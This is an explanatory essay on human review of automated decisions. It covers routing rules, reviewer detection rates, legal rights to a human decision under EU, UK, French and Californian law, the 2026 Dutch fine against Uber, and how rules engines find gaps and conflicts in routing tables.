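# Human review of automated decisions: routing, reviewers and the right to a human decision

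## What it means for a person to review an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software produces by following written rules or running a trained model. Banks use such software on loan applications, employers on job applications and public offices on claims for benefits. Human review means that a person, the reviewer, examines an automated decision and can uphold or change it. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper on the law and ethics of the subject, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among the governments that have endorsed some version of a right to human review. An endorsement still leaves open who reviews which decisions, when and with how much time.

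### One claim, from application to appeal

A hypothetical benefit office makes 10,000 decisions a month with software, and 500 of them are wrong, meaning the office refuses people who qualify or pays them too little or too much. It has five reviewers, each with 150 working hours a month. A review takes 30 minutes, so together they can review 1,500 decisions a month, or 15%.

A woman applies to this office for help with her rent. She gives her income, rent and household size, and the office adds data that other bodies hold on her, including her employer's payroll record. In *Minding the machine*, an early legal study of automated profiling, Bygrave (2000) expected assessments to rely increasingly on data that third parties had already collected and less on what people supplied themselves. In her case, the problem starts with the payroll record, which counts a one-off bonus as monthly pay.

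The software then turns the data into an outcome. In some offices it is a rules engine, which applies a list of condition-and-action rules to the facts of each case (for example, if income is above the limit, refuse). In others it is a trained model, which may attach a confidence score, its own estimate of how likely its output is to be right. The software applies the income limit correctly, but the income figure it has for the woman is wrong, so she gets a refusal.

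Routing is the choice of which automated decisions go to a reviewer and which take effect without one. The office can write a routing rule, which sends a case to a reviewer if it meets a set condition, such as being a refusal to a household with children. Or it can use deferral, in which a model passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. The EDPS (2026), the data protection regulator for the EU's own institutions, advises organisations to match their oversight to the risk, with lighter checks where less is at stake. This advice supports routing, but it doesn't help an office choose between two refusals of equal weight when it has time to review only one.

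Cases sent to a reviewer wait in the review queue. If the woman's file is among them, the reviewer may ring the employer, find the bonus and reverse the refusal. A decision that a person with authority reaches on the merits in this way is a human determination. Two rates measure how accurately reviewers handle the decisions they review. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong automated decisions that they correct. If the office picks its 1,500 files at random, they will contain about 75 of the month's 500 wrong decisions, and if the reviewers correct 45 of those, d is 0.6. The false-overturn rate, f, is the share of right automated decisions that they wrongly change. Right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1 at this office, so even a small f can turn many right decisions into wrong ones.

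Finally the office sends the woman a notice of the outcome, and she can appeal. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of submissions on how people should contest algorithmic decisions, distinguishes internal review from external review by a body other than the original decision maker, such as a tribunal, ombudsman or court. In one submission, the Law Council of Australia proposed that people challenging a public body go through internal review, then an independent regulator, then the courts.

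A person can intervene at three points: before the decision, before it takes effect, and after a complaint. A caseworker who reads the software's output, makes the phone call and then decides is intervening before the decision. A reviewer who catches the refusal in the queue intervenes before it takes effect, and the woman may never learn that anything went wrong. An appeal officer intervenes after a complaint, when the woman has already gone without the money for some weeks, and never sees the file if she doesn't complain.

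The European Commission had the middle point in mind in 1992, when it commented on a draft of the EU's first data protection law. According to Bygrave, the Commission accepted that a lender could grant loans on an automatic score alone. If the score was negative, it suggested that the lender delay its final answer until it had done a "flesh and blood" study of the case. This is in effect a routing rule that lets approvals through automatically and sends refusals to a person. The same rule would work at the benefit office as long as the software refused no more than 1,500 people a month.

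### A necessary step or a supervisor

Reviewers can also differ in what happens when they do nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases its whole classification of human involvement on this difference. If the process can't produce a decision without the person's contribution, the person is a "gate", usually called a "human in the loop". If the software produces decisions by default and the person can only prevent, modify or override them, the person is a supervisor, or "switch", usually called a "human on the loop".

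Requiring a person's approval and giving them a chance to veto can look almost alike, so the distinction is easy to miss. A well-known scale of automation from 2000 puts the two at adjacent levels. At one, the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux see a difference in kind between the person's roles at these two levels. If the benefit office's reviewers were away for a week, an approval rule would leave the refusals waiting and applicants would hear nothing. Under a 48-hour veto, refusal letters that no reviewer had read would start going out on the third day.

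Whether the reviewer can act before a decision takes effect matters more than how long she takes. Reviewers who check a week's refusals as a batch before the office releases them can still stop each one, but if they check the refusals after release, they can only correct the system for future decisions. Appeals don't fit neatly into this distinction, because an appeal officer reopens a single decision that has already taken effect. It is probably simplest to treat an appeal as a new decision process in which the officer is a necessary step.

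When an office routes its cases, human review is a necessary step for the 1,500 decisions in the queue if the office holds them until the reviewer has finished. The other 8,500 take effect without anyone looking at them. The claim that such an office "keeps a human in the loop" is then true for only a minority of applicants.

A reviewer who must click "approve" on every file can do so without reading any, so requiring her approval guarantees very little by itself. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared supervisor may protect people better than a mandatory approval step, though they argue from definitions and do not measure how either arrangement performs. They also point out that one person often holds both roles, and that the roles conflict. A reviewer at the benefit office who clears 300 files a month is part of the process, and she may be badly placed to notice that the payroll feed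 is wrong for everybody. They propose that somebody else, at another level of the organisation, look at the pattern across cases.

### When a decision counts as solely automated

Most legal rights in this area apply only to solely automated decisions, meaning those in which no person was meaningfully involved. Bygrave noted that on a strict reading of "solely", hardly any decision would qualify, because people write the programs, and the rule would have no practical effect. He proposed a relative reading, under which a decision is solely automated if no person actively assesses the result before it becomes a decision, even when an official's name is on it.

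Regulators have since taken much the same line. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, cites 2018 EU guidelines under which an organisation cannot escape the rules "by fabricating human involvement", for example by having someone routinely apply the machine's profiles without any actual influence on the result. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* now puts the test in statute, with the phrase "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Baum and Laux contrast EU data protection law, whose wording a perfunctory human check could satisfy, with the EU's AI Act, which requires effective oversight. The contrast holds for the wording, but regulators' stricter reading of data protection law weakens it somewhat.

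LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance for public bodies in London, explains that human review has two legal functions. It helps to determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is also a duty that organisations owe under data protection law. The first function creates an awkward incentive. An office that puts a real reviewer into each decision leaves the stricter regime for solely automated decisions. An office with a token reviewer formally remains under that regime, but both offices' files carry a reviewer's signature, so an outsider will struggle to tell them apart.

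### Three forms of the right

Laws and charters that promise a human decision can mean a right to contest an automated decision, a right to opt out of one, or a ban on decisions by machines. Shany's 2023 survey, *From digital rights to international human rights*, finds each of these somewhere, in force or on paper, and describes the content of the right as still changing.

Under a right to contest, the software decides first, and the woman asks for a person to look at her refusal after she receives it. This may help her only modestly. On Bygrave's reading of the EU's 1995 rules, an organisation that received an objection had to critically review the criteria behind the decision but was free to keep them. The Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty, Convention 108+, has a weaker version, which allows a solely automated decision as long as the organisation considers the person's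 views.

A right to opt out lets a benefit claimant ask for a caseworker to handle her claim instead of software. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a statement of principles, includes an option of this kind. *The right to human decision* warns that the line between a "human" and an "AI" decision is not always clear. For example, the caseworker may be looking at the same faulty payroll record the software used, with the software's suggested outcome beside it.

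Exclusion bars machines from a whole kind of decision, without anyone having to request it. French law has the clearest example, which *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018) restated in April 2018. A court decision that involves assessing a person's conduct may not be based, even partly, on automated processing meant to evaluate that person's personality. Other decisions with legal or significant effects may not be based *solely* on such processing, so an official may consult a profile as long as something else also supports the decision.

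The forms also differ in who has to act. Contesting and opting out help people who know that software was involved and are willing to object. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, saw the same problem in the long dispute over whether the EU rule is a right that individuals must invoke or a prohibition that applies automatically. If it is only a right to invoke, organisations may be tempted to break the rule and hope that nobody objects. Exclusion also protects people who don't object, but it binds those who would have preferred an automated decision.

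### Where the right comes from

The right to a human decision began in France in the 1970s, after press reports of a government plan, SAFARI, to link the state's files on each citizen through a single identifier. The government's draft law of 1976 barred courts and public administrations from basing judgements of human conduct solely on automated processing, and parliament extended the bar to private organisations in the Act of 1978. Djeffal summarises a Senate report whose rapporteur had noticed "crime coefficients" in the United States, feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", and admitted that human decisions were fallible too. Hardly any other country followed until the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995. Article 15 of the directive obliged every member state to grant a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or significant effects that rested solely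 on automated processing of data meant to evaluate personal aspects, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. It had exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. States could implement it differently. Norway, which is outside the EU, gave individuals a right they could exercise, while Belgium enacted a prohibition. Bygrave compared Article 15 to a house of cards, because the right fell away if any one of its conditions failed. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and which has applied since 2018, replaced Article 15. It dropped the condition about personal aspects, added explicit consent as an exception, and named human intervention as a minimum safeguard. The European Parliament had also wanted to cover profiling-based decisions that were "solely or predominantly" automated, which would have included many cases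 where a person plays a minor part, but those words were dropped in the negotiations. Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the United Kingdom, which had kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, moved to a more permissive version on 5 February 2026.

### Four views and four questions

People who want automated decisions checked disagree about what the benefit office's five reviewers should do. Some would have them answer requests, so that anyone affected by a decision can reach a person. Others would write rules that send certain cases to a reviewer without anyone asking, such as those with a child in the household. Researchers who work on deferral would send reviewers the decisions most likely to be wrong. Still others would have reviewers check the system instead of individual decisions. Huq (2020) takes a similar position in *A Right to a Human Decision*,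 proposing a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, one whose estimates match actual outcomes, rather than a right to a human one.

These camps disagree on four questions. The first is whether an office can write complete routing rules in advance, or whether cases will keep turning up that the rules don't cover. The second is whether reviewers correct the machine's mistakes or let them through because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The third is whether different reviewers reach the same decision on the same case or vary a lot. This unwanted variation is called noise, and researchers can gauge it with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two reviewers and corrects for agreement by chance. The fourth is whether there are enough reviewers with enough time, since a full review of the month's 10,000 decisions would take 5,000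 hours and the office has 750.

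## The case for letting anyone affected reach a person

The woman whose rent claim failed over a bonus needs one person at the benefit office to hear about the bonus, ring her employer and correct a figure. Supporters of review on request give four main reasons for letting everyone affected by an automated decision reach such a person.

### What a person can add

The most practical reason is that a form only collects the facts its designers thought of. The benefit office asks for income, but not whether last month's pay was typical. The same gap can hurt drivers on Uber, the ride-hailing platform. Uber's systems suspended drivers flagged for taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares, according to Sterling's August 2026 Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. A driver may have left the route because of an accident ahead, or because the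 passenger asked him to. If no data feed records the reason, somebody has to ask the driver.

A further reason is that people should have a say in decisions about them. The European Commission gave this reason in 1990, when it first proposed the EU rule. In a passage that Bygrave quotes, it warned that deciding from someone's "data shadow" alone "deprives the individual of the capacity to influence decision-making processes". The US Supreme Court had taken a similar view in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). It held that New York had to give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, partly because written submissions "do not afford the flexibility of oral presentations". A claimant talking to an official can find out which point worries the official and answer it.

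The argument from dignity goes further, because it would hold even if the software were always right. German constitutional law has long held that the state may not treat a person as a mere object of its procedures, and opponents of purely automated decisions often argue similarly. Engadget's *Uber hit with a nearly $1 billion fine for automatically deactivating drivers* reports a blunt version from Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch data protection authority, who said a computer shouldn't decide "on its own" when a lot is at stake for the person.

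The last reason is that somebody should answer for the decision. The French rapporteur expressed a similar concern in the 1970s, fearing a "flight from responsibility". If an official considers the woman's refusal and signs it, then she, his manager or a court can ask him why, whereas a refusal by software may come with only a reference number.

These reasons have different weak points. The argument from missing facts fails if reviewers ignore what people tell them or if the software already had everything relevant. The argument from dignity doesn't depend on accuracy, so more accurate software wouldn't refute it, but it is weaker when the reviewer reads a script from a screen and treats the caller as a file number. Huq rejects the premise that human decisions are what should be protected, and would rather give people a well-calibrated machine decision.

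### Asking for a person, or having one for every refusal

People use "the right to a human decision" to mean either a right to ask for a review or a duty to have a person make every adverse decision. The duty takes far more of reviewers' time. Suppose the benefit office refuses 2,000 of its 10,000 claims each month. If a person has to decide every refusal, at 30 minutes each, the work takes 1,000 hours, and the five reviewers have 750. If one in ten of the people refused asks for a review, the reviews take 100 hours.

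Under the duty, a reviewer checks the woman's refusal before it takes effect, even if she doesn't know that the office uses software. This fits the arguments from dignity and answerability, since neither depends on anyone complaining. Review on request fits the argument from missing facts well, because she can tell the reviewer about the bonus when she complains. A reviewer who only rereads the file would see the same wrong income figure that the software used.

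California's SB 1120, a health insurance law, makes human review the insurer's duty, so the patient doesn't have to ask for it. An insurer may use software to help assess claims, but only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. German tax law and Canada's directive on automated decisions instead use written rules to select which cases go to a person.

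Most of the other laws rely at least partly on a request. The *Data Protection Act 2018* has separate rules for the police and other law-enforcement bodies.

| Law | Trigger | Who reviews | What the reviewer must do | Time limit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A request, after a solely automated decision with significant effects that rests on a contract or consent | Someone at the organisation with authority to change the decision | Assess all relevant data, including what the person adds | One month, extendable by two | Applies since 25 May 2018 |
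| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A request, after a significant solely automated decision | Someone at the organisation | Intervene; the articles don't define how | None in the articles; ministers can set one | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| UK *Data Protection Act 2018*, sections 50A to 50D | A request, after a significant adverse decision; no request where secrecy prevents one | Someone at the law-enforcement body | Intervene on request; take a meaningful part in any reconsideration without one | "As soon as reasonably practicable" for reconsideration without a request | Fully in force since 5 February 2026 |
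| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | A complaint, within six months, about a platform's decision such as removing a post or suspending an account | Appropriately qualified staff, as supervisors | Make sure the answer doesn't rest solely on automated means | "Timely", with no fixed period | Applies since 17 February 2024 |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | An opt-out, or an appeal if the business offers one instead | For appeals, a reviewer with authority to overturn the decision | Reconsider the decision in the light of what the person submits | 15 business days to act on an opt-out | Compliance from 1 January 2027 |
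| California SB 1120 | Any denial, delay or change of care for lack of medical necessity; no request | A licensed doctor or other competent licensed professional | Consider the treating provider's advice, the patient's history and the individual circumstances | Existing deadlines for insurers' reviews | In force since 1 January 2025 |

California's privacy rules normally let a person opt out of significant automated decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs and health care. But a business can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer. The business can therefore decide whether a person gets a human at the start or only after being turned down.

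Time limits matter because a claimant who is behind on her rent could lose her home while a lawful one-month deadline runs. The Digital Services Act sets no fixed deadline for a platform to review its suspension of a seller's account.

### Article 22 and the Council's October text

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice settled most of the dispute that Djeffal described. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that Article 22 of the GDPR lays down a prohibition in principle, which applies without individuals having to invoke it.

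The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. So the woman needs to ask for a reviewer only if an exception covers her case. If none does, the office should not have let the software decide alone. The wider the exceptions are, the more people have to ask for a reviewer.

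This is why a proposed change to the GDPR's wording on contracts became controversial. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft from the body that represents the member states, reproduces the Commission's version of Article 22, under which a decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The accompanying explanation adds that an organisation could use software alone even if a person could make the decision, but that if several automated options were equally effective, it should choose the least intrusive.

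The change reverses a fairly strict reading in the EU guidelines of 2018, under which automation isn't necessary for a contract if an effective and less intrusive means to the same end exists. A bank that could have a loan officer decide would therefore find it hard to claim the exception for software. Under the Commission's wording, having that option would no longer weaken the bank's claim.

The Commission justified its version as a way of giving organisations legal certainty. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy officer at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, disagrees. She argues that the test would come to depend on how a company designs its service, so that automation could become lawful "simply because the business model depends on it". She seems right about the contract exception, but the proposal replaced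 only the first two paragraphs of Article 22 and would have kept the third, which contains the right to human intervention. A borrower would have lost some of the protection that applies without a request, but could still have asked for human intervention.

The member states did not much like the change either. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the changes to Article 22 appeared to be gone from the Council's first compromise, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* described the proposal to weaken the article as "no longer present". The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the date of its press release, *Digital rulebook*. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* covers that position's GDPR amendments on pseudonymised data, excessive requests, scientific research, sensitive data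 in AI systems and breach notices. Neither that summary nor one published in November by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), lists a change to Article 22.

The October text therefore appears to leave Article 22 as it has stood since 2018, but the Council still has to agree a final law with the European Parliament. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes the Council's position as the member states' mandate for those talks. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the talks begin only when members of the Parliament have agreed their own position. The Commission's wording could come back during the talks.

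### The British version

The United Kingdom has gone further than the Commission's proposal. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance that the British data protection regulator opened for consultation in March, explains the new Articles 22A to 22D. These articles apply to solely automated decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. The draft discusses contract, consent, public task and legitimate interests as possible legal grounds. Tighter conditions apply to decisions that use special category data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

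British law now allows most decisions to be automated if safeguards are in place. A lender that uses software to refuse a loan no longer has to fit the refusal into one of three exceptions, though it still needs a lawful ground. The rejected applicant can still have a person review the refusal, but she will usually have to ask.

The police version of the safeguards, in the *Data Protection Act 2018* as amended, requires a law-enforcement body to tell people about the automated decisions it has taken about them and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. It counts a decision as significant only if the effect is adverse, whereas the general rule covers any legal or similarly significant effect.

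The police version also has an unusual exception for cases where telling a person about a decision would give away an investigation. The police may then skip the notice and the other safeguards, but they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect gets a human review without asking for it, and perhaps without ever learning of it. The wording is oddly generous to the suspect, because this review must be "meaningful", while the provision on requests refers only to "human intervention" and doesn't specify its quality.

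Ministers can fill such gaps or widen them. With Parliament's approval, the Secretary of State may make regulations declaring that a described kind of case counts or does not count as having meaningful human involvement, and could also add safeguards or set deadlines for them. Articles 22A to 22D come with matching powers, so a future government could rule, without passing a new Act, that a quick check of a screen is or is not enough for some class of decisions. The ICO plans to use its guidance as a basis for a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

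### What the law accepts as a real review

An organisation can avoid the rules on solely automated decisions by putting a person into the process, so regulators and courts have had to specify what that person must be able to do. The same requirements help in judging a review after a complaint. They come from several laws and fit together fairly well.

The EU guidelines of 2018, which the European Data Protection Board (the body of national regulators) has endorsed, require oversight by somebody with the "authority and competence to change the decision". A clerk who can only forward objections to the software team doesn't meet this standard. Neither does a reviewer who needs a manager's signature to overturn a refusal, if the manager never gives it.

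The reviewer has to understand what the software's output means. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. EU legislators have postponed these duties to December 2027 at the earliest.

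The guidelines ask the reviewer to consider all the relevant data. After a complaint, this includes any additional information the person has provided. At the benefit office, a reviewer who sees only the software's summary ("income above limit") can't find the bonus. She needs the payroll record, the woman's explanation and permission to ring the employer.

California's privacy rules combine all of this in their definition of human involvement. The person must know how to interpret and use the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A business that fails any of these conditions is using automated decision-making, even if its job titles suggest otherwise.

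Even an able reviewer may add nothing if the outcome is already fixed when the file reaches her. In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a score for her creditworthiness. When she asked the agency about the score, it gave her only general information and argued that it had merely produced a number while the bank made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The EU Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower could be left without an explanation from either, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and the agency would owe her no explanation of a decision.

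The ruling matters to any office whose staff work from a machine's recommendation. An employee who signs every refusal the score suggests does not make those refusals human decisions. The British statutes also require organisations to consider how far a decision was reached by profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person, when they judge whether human involvement was meaningful. Neither test sets a percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. If reviewers agree with the software 95% of the time, they might be rubber-stamping its recommendations or the software might be very good, and the office would need other evidence to tell which.

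The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied these ideas to real reviewers in April 2023, in cases drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, a rival platform. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers it accused of fraud. It said a specialist team had examined the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed, describing the human part in the deactivations as not much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had not shown what its employees were qualified to judge, and the drivers had not had a proper conversation with any of them. In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to give drivers information about the fraud scores and earnings profiles its software had assigned them.

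The two Dutch courts differed on what proof a company needs when it says people checked its cases. The lower court accepted a description of the process, while the appeal court wanted to know what the reviewers actually did. An organisation that wants to rely on its reviewers would be wise to record what they looked at, what they changed and why. The 2018 guidelines already advise organisations to record the degree of human involvement when they assess the risks of a system.

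### The Uber fine of August 2026

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions began with a complaint in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, went to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint, which the association extended in 2021, covered the information Uber gave drivers, the transfer of their data outside the EU, and automated decisions to disconnect them. Uber's main European establishment is in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority led the investigation and the CNIL worked with it on the evidence and the draft decision.

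The Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in July 2024 for the data transfers. On 17 August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000 over its automated decisions. According to Sterling's report, this is the second-largest fine under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

The decision concerns events between 2018 and 2022, when Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers it suspected of fraud, for example because they seemed to accept trips without intending to complete them. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, and the authority found that some of these blocks were permanent. In the CNIL's account, the Dutch authority treated all the blocks as automated individual decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". It considered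 the effect significant because a blocked driver can't earn money on the platform. Verdier said drivers lost their income through Uber "from one moment to the next".

Uber rejects both the decision and the size of the fine. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company takes drivers' rights seriously, and that its policies include human reviews and opportunities to dispute a suspension. Uber says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. The authority says that computers sometimes permanently deactivated drivers for low ratings, but Uber says that it has never automated such decisions. Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

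That figure covers only one reason in one year. It leaves out temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and the other years from 2018 to 2022, so it isn't the total number of drivers that software blocked. Still, the regulator did not need thousands of dismissals to impose a fine of this size. It calculated the amount as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025, and the GDPR caps fines for this type of breach at 4% of worldwide annual turnover.

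Uber told Reuters that it would appeal, and Engadget, citing the authority, reported that it already had. Earlier Dutch fines against Uber were also unresolved (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). Sterling notes that courts and regulators often reduce or reverse headline fines after years of appeals. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

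If the authority's findings survive the appeal, they will settle that a right to complain later doesn't make up for having no person involved in the original decision. Uber's defence relies partly on the drivers' chance to dispute a suspension afterwards, but the authority objected to how the suspension itself was decided. Under the Commission's proposed version of Article 22, Uber could have argued more easily that instant suspension was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even though an employee could have made the decision. It would then have needed to show that its disputes process worked.

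### Does the right only help people who know to ask?

Critics of review on request say that it helps people who understand what has happened to them, have time to complain and expect somebody to listen. The Uber drivers noticed the decision at once, because they could no longer work. An association complained for them, and a group of specialists helped them get their data. Even with this help, six years passed between the complaint and the fine. The woman with the rent claim has a refusal letter and nobody to help her, and a claimant whose award is too low may not notice the error.

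It is hard to know how many people use the right, because the GDPR doesn't require organisations to publish how many people ask for human intervention under Article 22 or how many of them succeed. The Digital Services Act does require online platforms to publish the number of complaints they receive, the decisions they take on them, the median time they need and the number of decisions they reverse. Small companies are largely exempt. The GDPR wouldn't require the benefit office to publish such figures, so unless its managers chose to count the requests themselves, they couldn't tell whether people were satisfied or just not using the right.

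Suppose that 400 of the office's 500 wrong decisions in the month are among its 2,000 refusals, and that the other 100 are wrong amounts. If one in ten of the people rightly refused and one in ten of those wrongly refused ask for a review, the reviewers get 200 files, 40 of them wrong. With a detection rate of 0.6, they correct 24. The random check of 1,500 files corrected 45, so in this case the objection holds, and review on request misses more errors in total.

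The 200 reviews take only 100 hours, though, against 750 for the random check. They yield about four times as many corrections per hour, because one refusal in five is wrong in this example, compared with one decision in 20 overall. Review on request would correct more errors in total than the random check if about 19% of the people refused asked for it, and it would still take less than 190 hours. That share would be lower if wrongly refused people ask more often than others, as seems plausible. The calculation leaves out who asks. If people with poor English or no internet access ask half as often, their wrong refusals are corrected half as often, even when the total looks respectable.

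One good reply from defenders of the right is that the law can make it easier to ask for human review. The British safeguards require organisations to inform people of decisions made about them, which is more useful than a general line about automation in a privacy policy. The woman's refusal letter could include the income figure the software used and a number to call. This would probably help her more than a longer list of rights, since she would see at once that the figure was wrong.

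Another reply is that one complaint can help people who never made one. The GDPR allows non-profit bodies to act for individuals, as the Ligue des droits de l'Homme did for the French drivers. The Dutch decision concerns Uber's practice across several years, and if it stands, Uber will have to change how it treats drivers who have never heard of the complaint. A reviewer at the benefit office who finds a bonus counted as monthly pay can also report the fault, and the office can then look for other claimants with the same problem, but only if someone has the job of passing such findings on.

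Defenders can also say that the right was never meant only to correct errors. On the arguments from dignity and being heard, it matters that the woman can reach a person if she wants one, just as the right to vote matters to people who stay home on election day. This is a fair point about people who choose not to ask, but it doesn't cover people who never learned that software had made the decision, because they never had the chance to choose.

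The remaining reply is to have a person review decisions without a request when those affected can't make one. The British police rules already do this for suspects who must not learn of a decision, and SB 1120 does it for patients whose insurer wants to refuse care. The same approach would protect a claimant whose award is £40 a month too low and who has no reason to suspect it. The office can't have a person review all 10,000 decisions, so it would need a way to pick out hers.

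## The case for written rules that pick the cases a person sees

A claimant who doesn't know her award is £40 a month too low won't complain. The benefit office can still find her file if it sets rules in advance for which files a reviewer must see. A rule could, for example, require review whenever the income on the application differs from the payroll record. If that difference caused her low award, a reviewer would see her file without her having to do anything.

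Supporters of written routing rules argue that they give two claimants with the same facts the same treatment, whoever is on duty and however many files are waiting. German tax offices used to fall well short of this. In 2006 the federal audit office criticised "green weeks", when tax offices let returns through practically unchecked. A tax adviser who knew the dates could put less work into a return and charge less for it.

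An office can also publish its rules, so that a claimant can object that the office broke its own rule in her case or that the rule itself is unfair. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has published one of the conditions it uses to sort visitor visa applications. According to its *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), certain people whom Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years can get streamlined processing. A first-time applicant can see that this condition doesn't help her, and can argue about whether it should exist.

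Rules are also easy to test before anyone depends on them. The benefit office can run a new rule over last month's 10,000 files and count how many would have gone to a reviewer. It could do the same with a trained model, but with a short list of rules it can also check every possible combination of conditions, including those that didn't come up last month.

### How a rules engine handles a file

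A rules engine stores the facts of a case as named values, such as income = £1,950, income limit = £1,800 and children = 1. It compares them with the conditions of every rule, such as a rule to refuse a claim if income is above the limit. When all of a rule's conditions hold, the rule "fires" and the engine carries out its action.

Some actions add a new fact to the file. When the income rule fires, for example, it adds a refusal. A routing rule that sends refusals of households with children to a reviewer can fire only after that. The engine therefore keeps going through the rules until no new ones fire.

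Sometimes two rules apply to the same file and call for different actions, so the office has to settle in advance which one wins. It can rank the rules by hand, use whichever comes first in the list, or prefer the one with more conditions, on the assumption that somebody wrote it as an exception. For routing, the safest choice is to let any rule that sends a file to a reviewer override any rule that lets the decision through, because a needless review takes this office half an hour, while a claimant who is wrongly refused can lose her home.

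If no rule applies to a file, the engine uses a default, which either sends the file to a reviewer or lets the decision take effect. This default determines what happens to everyone whose situation the rule writers overlooked.

### A routing table with eight rows

Suppose the office writes four routing rules, each of which sounds sensible:

- Child rule: if the outcome is a refusal and there is a child in the household, send the file to a reviewer.
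- Mismatch rule: if the income on the application and in the payroll record differ by more than a tenth, send the file to a reviewer.
- Quick-award rule: if the outcome is an award and there is no child, let it take effect.
- Quick-refusal rule: if the outcome is a refusal, there is no child and the income figures agree, let it take effect.

These rules use three yes-or-no questions, which have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations of answers. A decision table lists all eight, with invented counts for the office's previous month in the last column.

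| Row | Refusal? | Child? | Income figures differ? | Rules that fire | Result | Files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Child, mismatch | Reviewer | 150 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Child | Reviewer | 450 |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Mismatch | Reviewer | 250 |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Quick-refusal | Takes effect | 1,150 |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Mismatch | Reviewer | 150 |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | None | Missing | 2,250 |
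| 7 | No | No | Yes | Mismatch, quick-award | Conflict | 250 |
| 8 | No | No | No | Quick-award | Takes effect | 5,350 |

Software can find gaps and conflicts by listing the rules that apply to each row. A gap is a row where no rule applies. Here, that is row 6, which covers awards to families whose income figures agree. A conflict is a row where two rules apply and call for different actions, as in row 7. Two rules also apply to row 1, but they don't conflict because both send the file to a reviewer.

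With 30 yes-or-no conditions, the table would have more than a billion rows, so software that checks large rule sets avoids writing them all out. To find conflicts, it can compare the rules two at a time. Two rules can fire on the same case unless one requires a "yes" where the other requires a "no". The mismatch rule has no condition on the outcome or on children, and the quick-award rule has none on the income figures, so both can fire on the same case. To find gaps, the software looks for a set of answers for which no rule fires, a problem that general-purpose logic solvers handle well.

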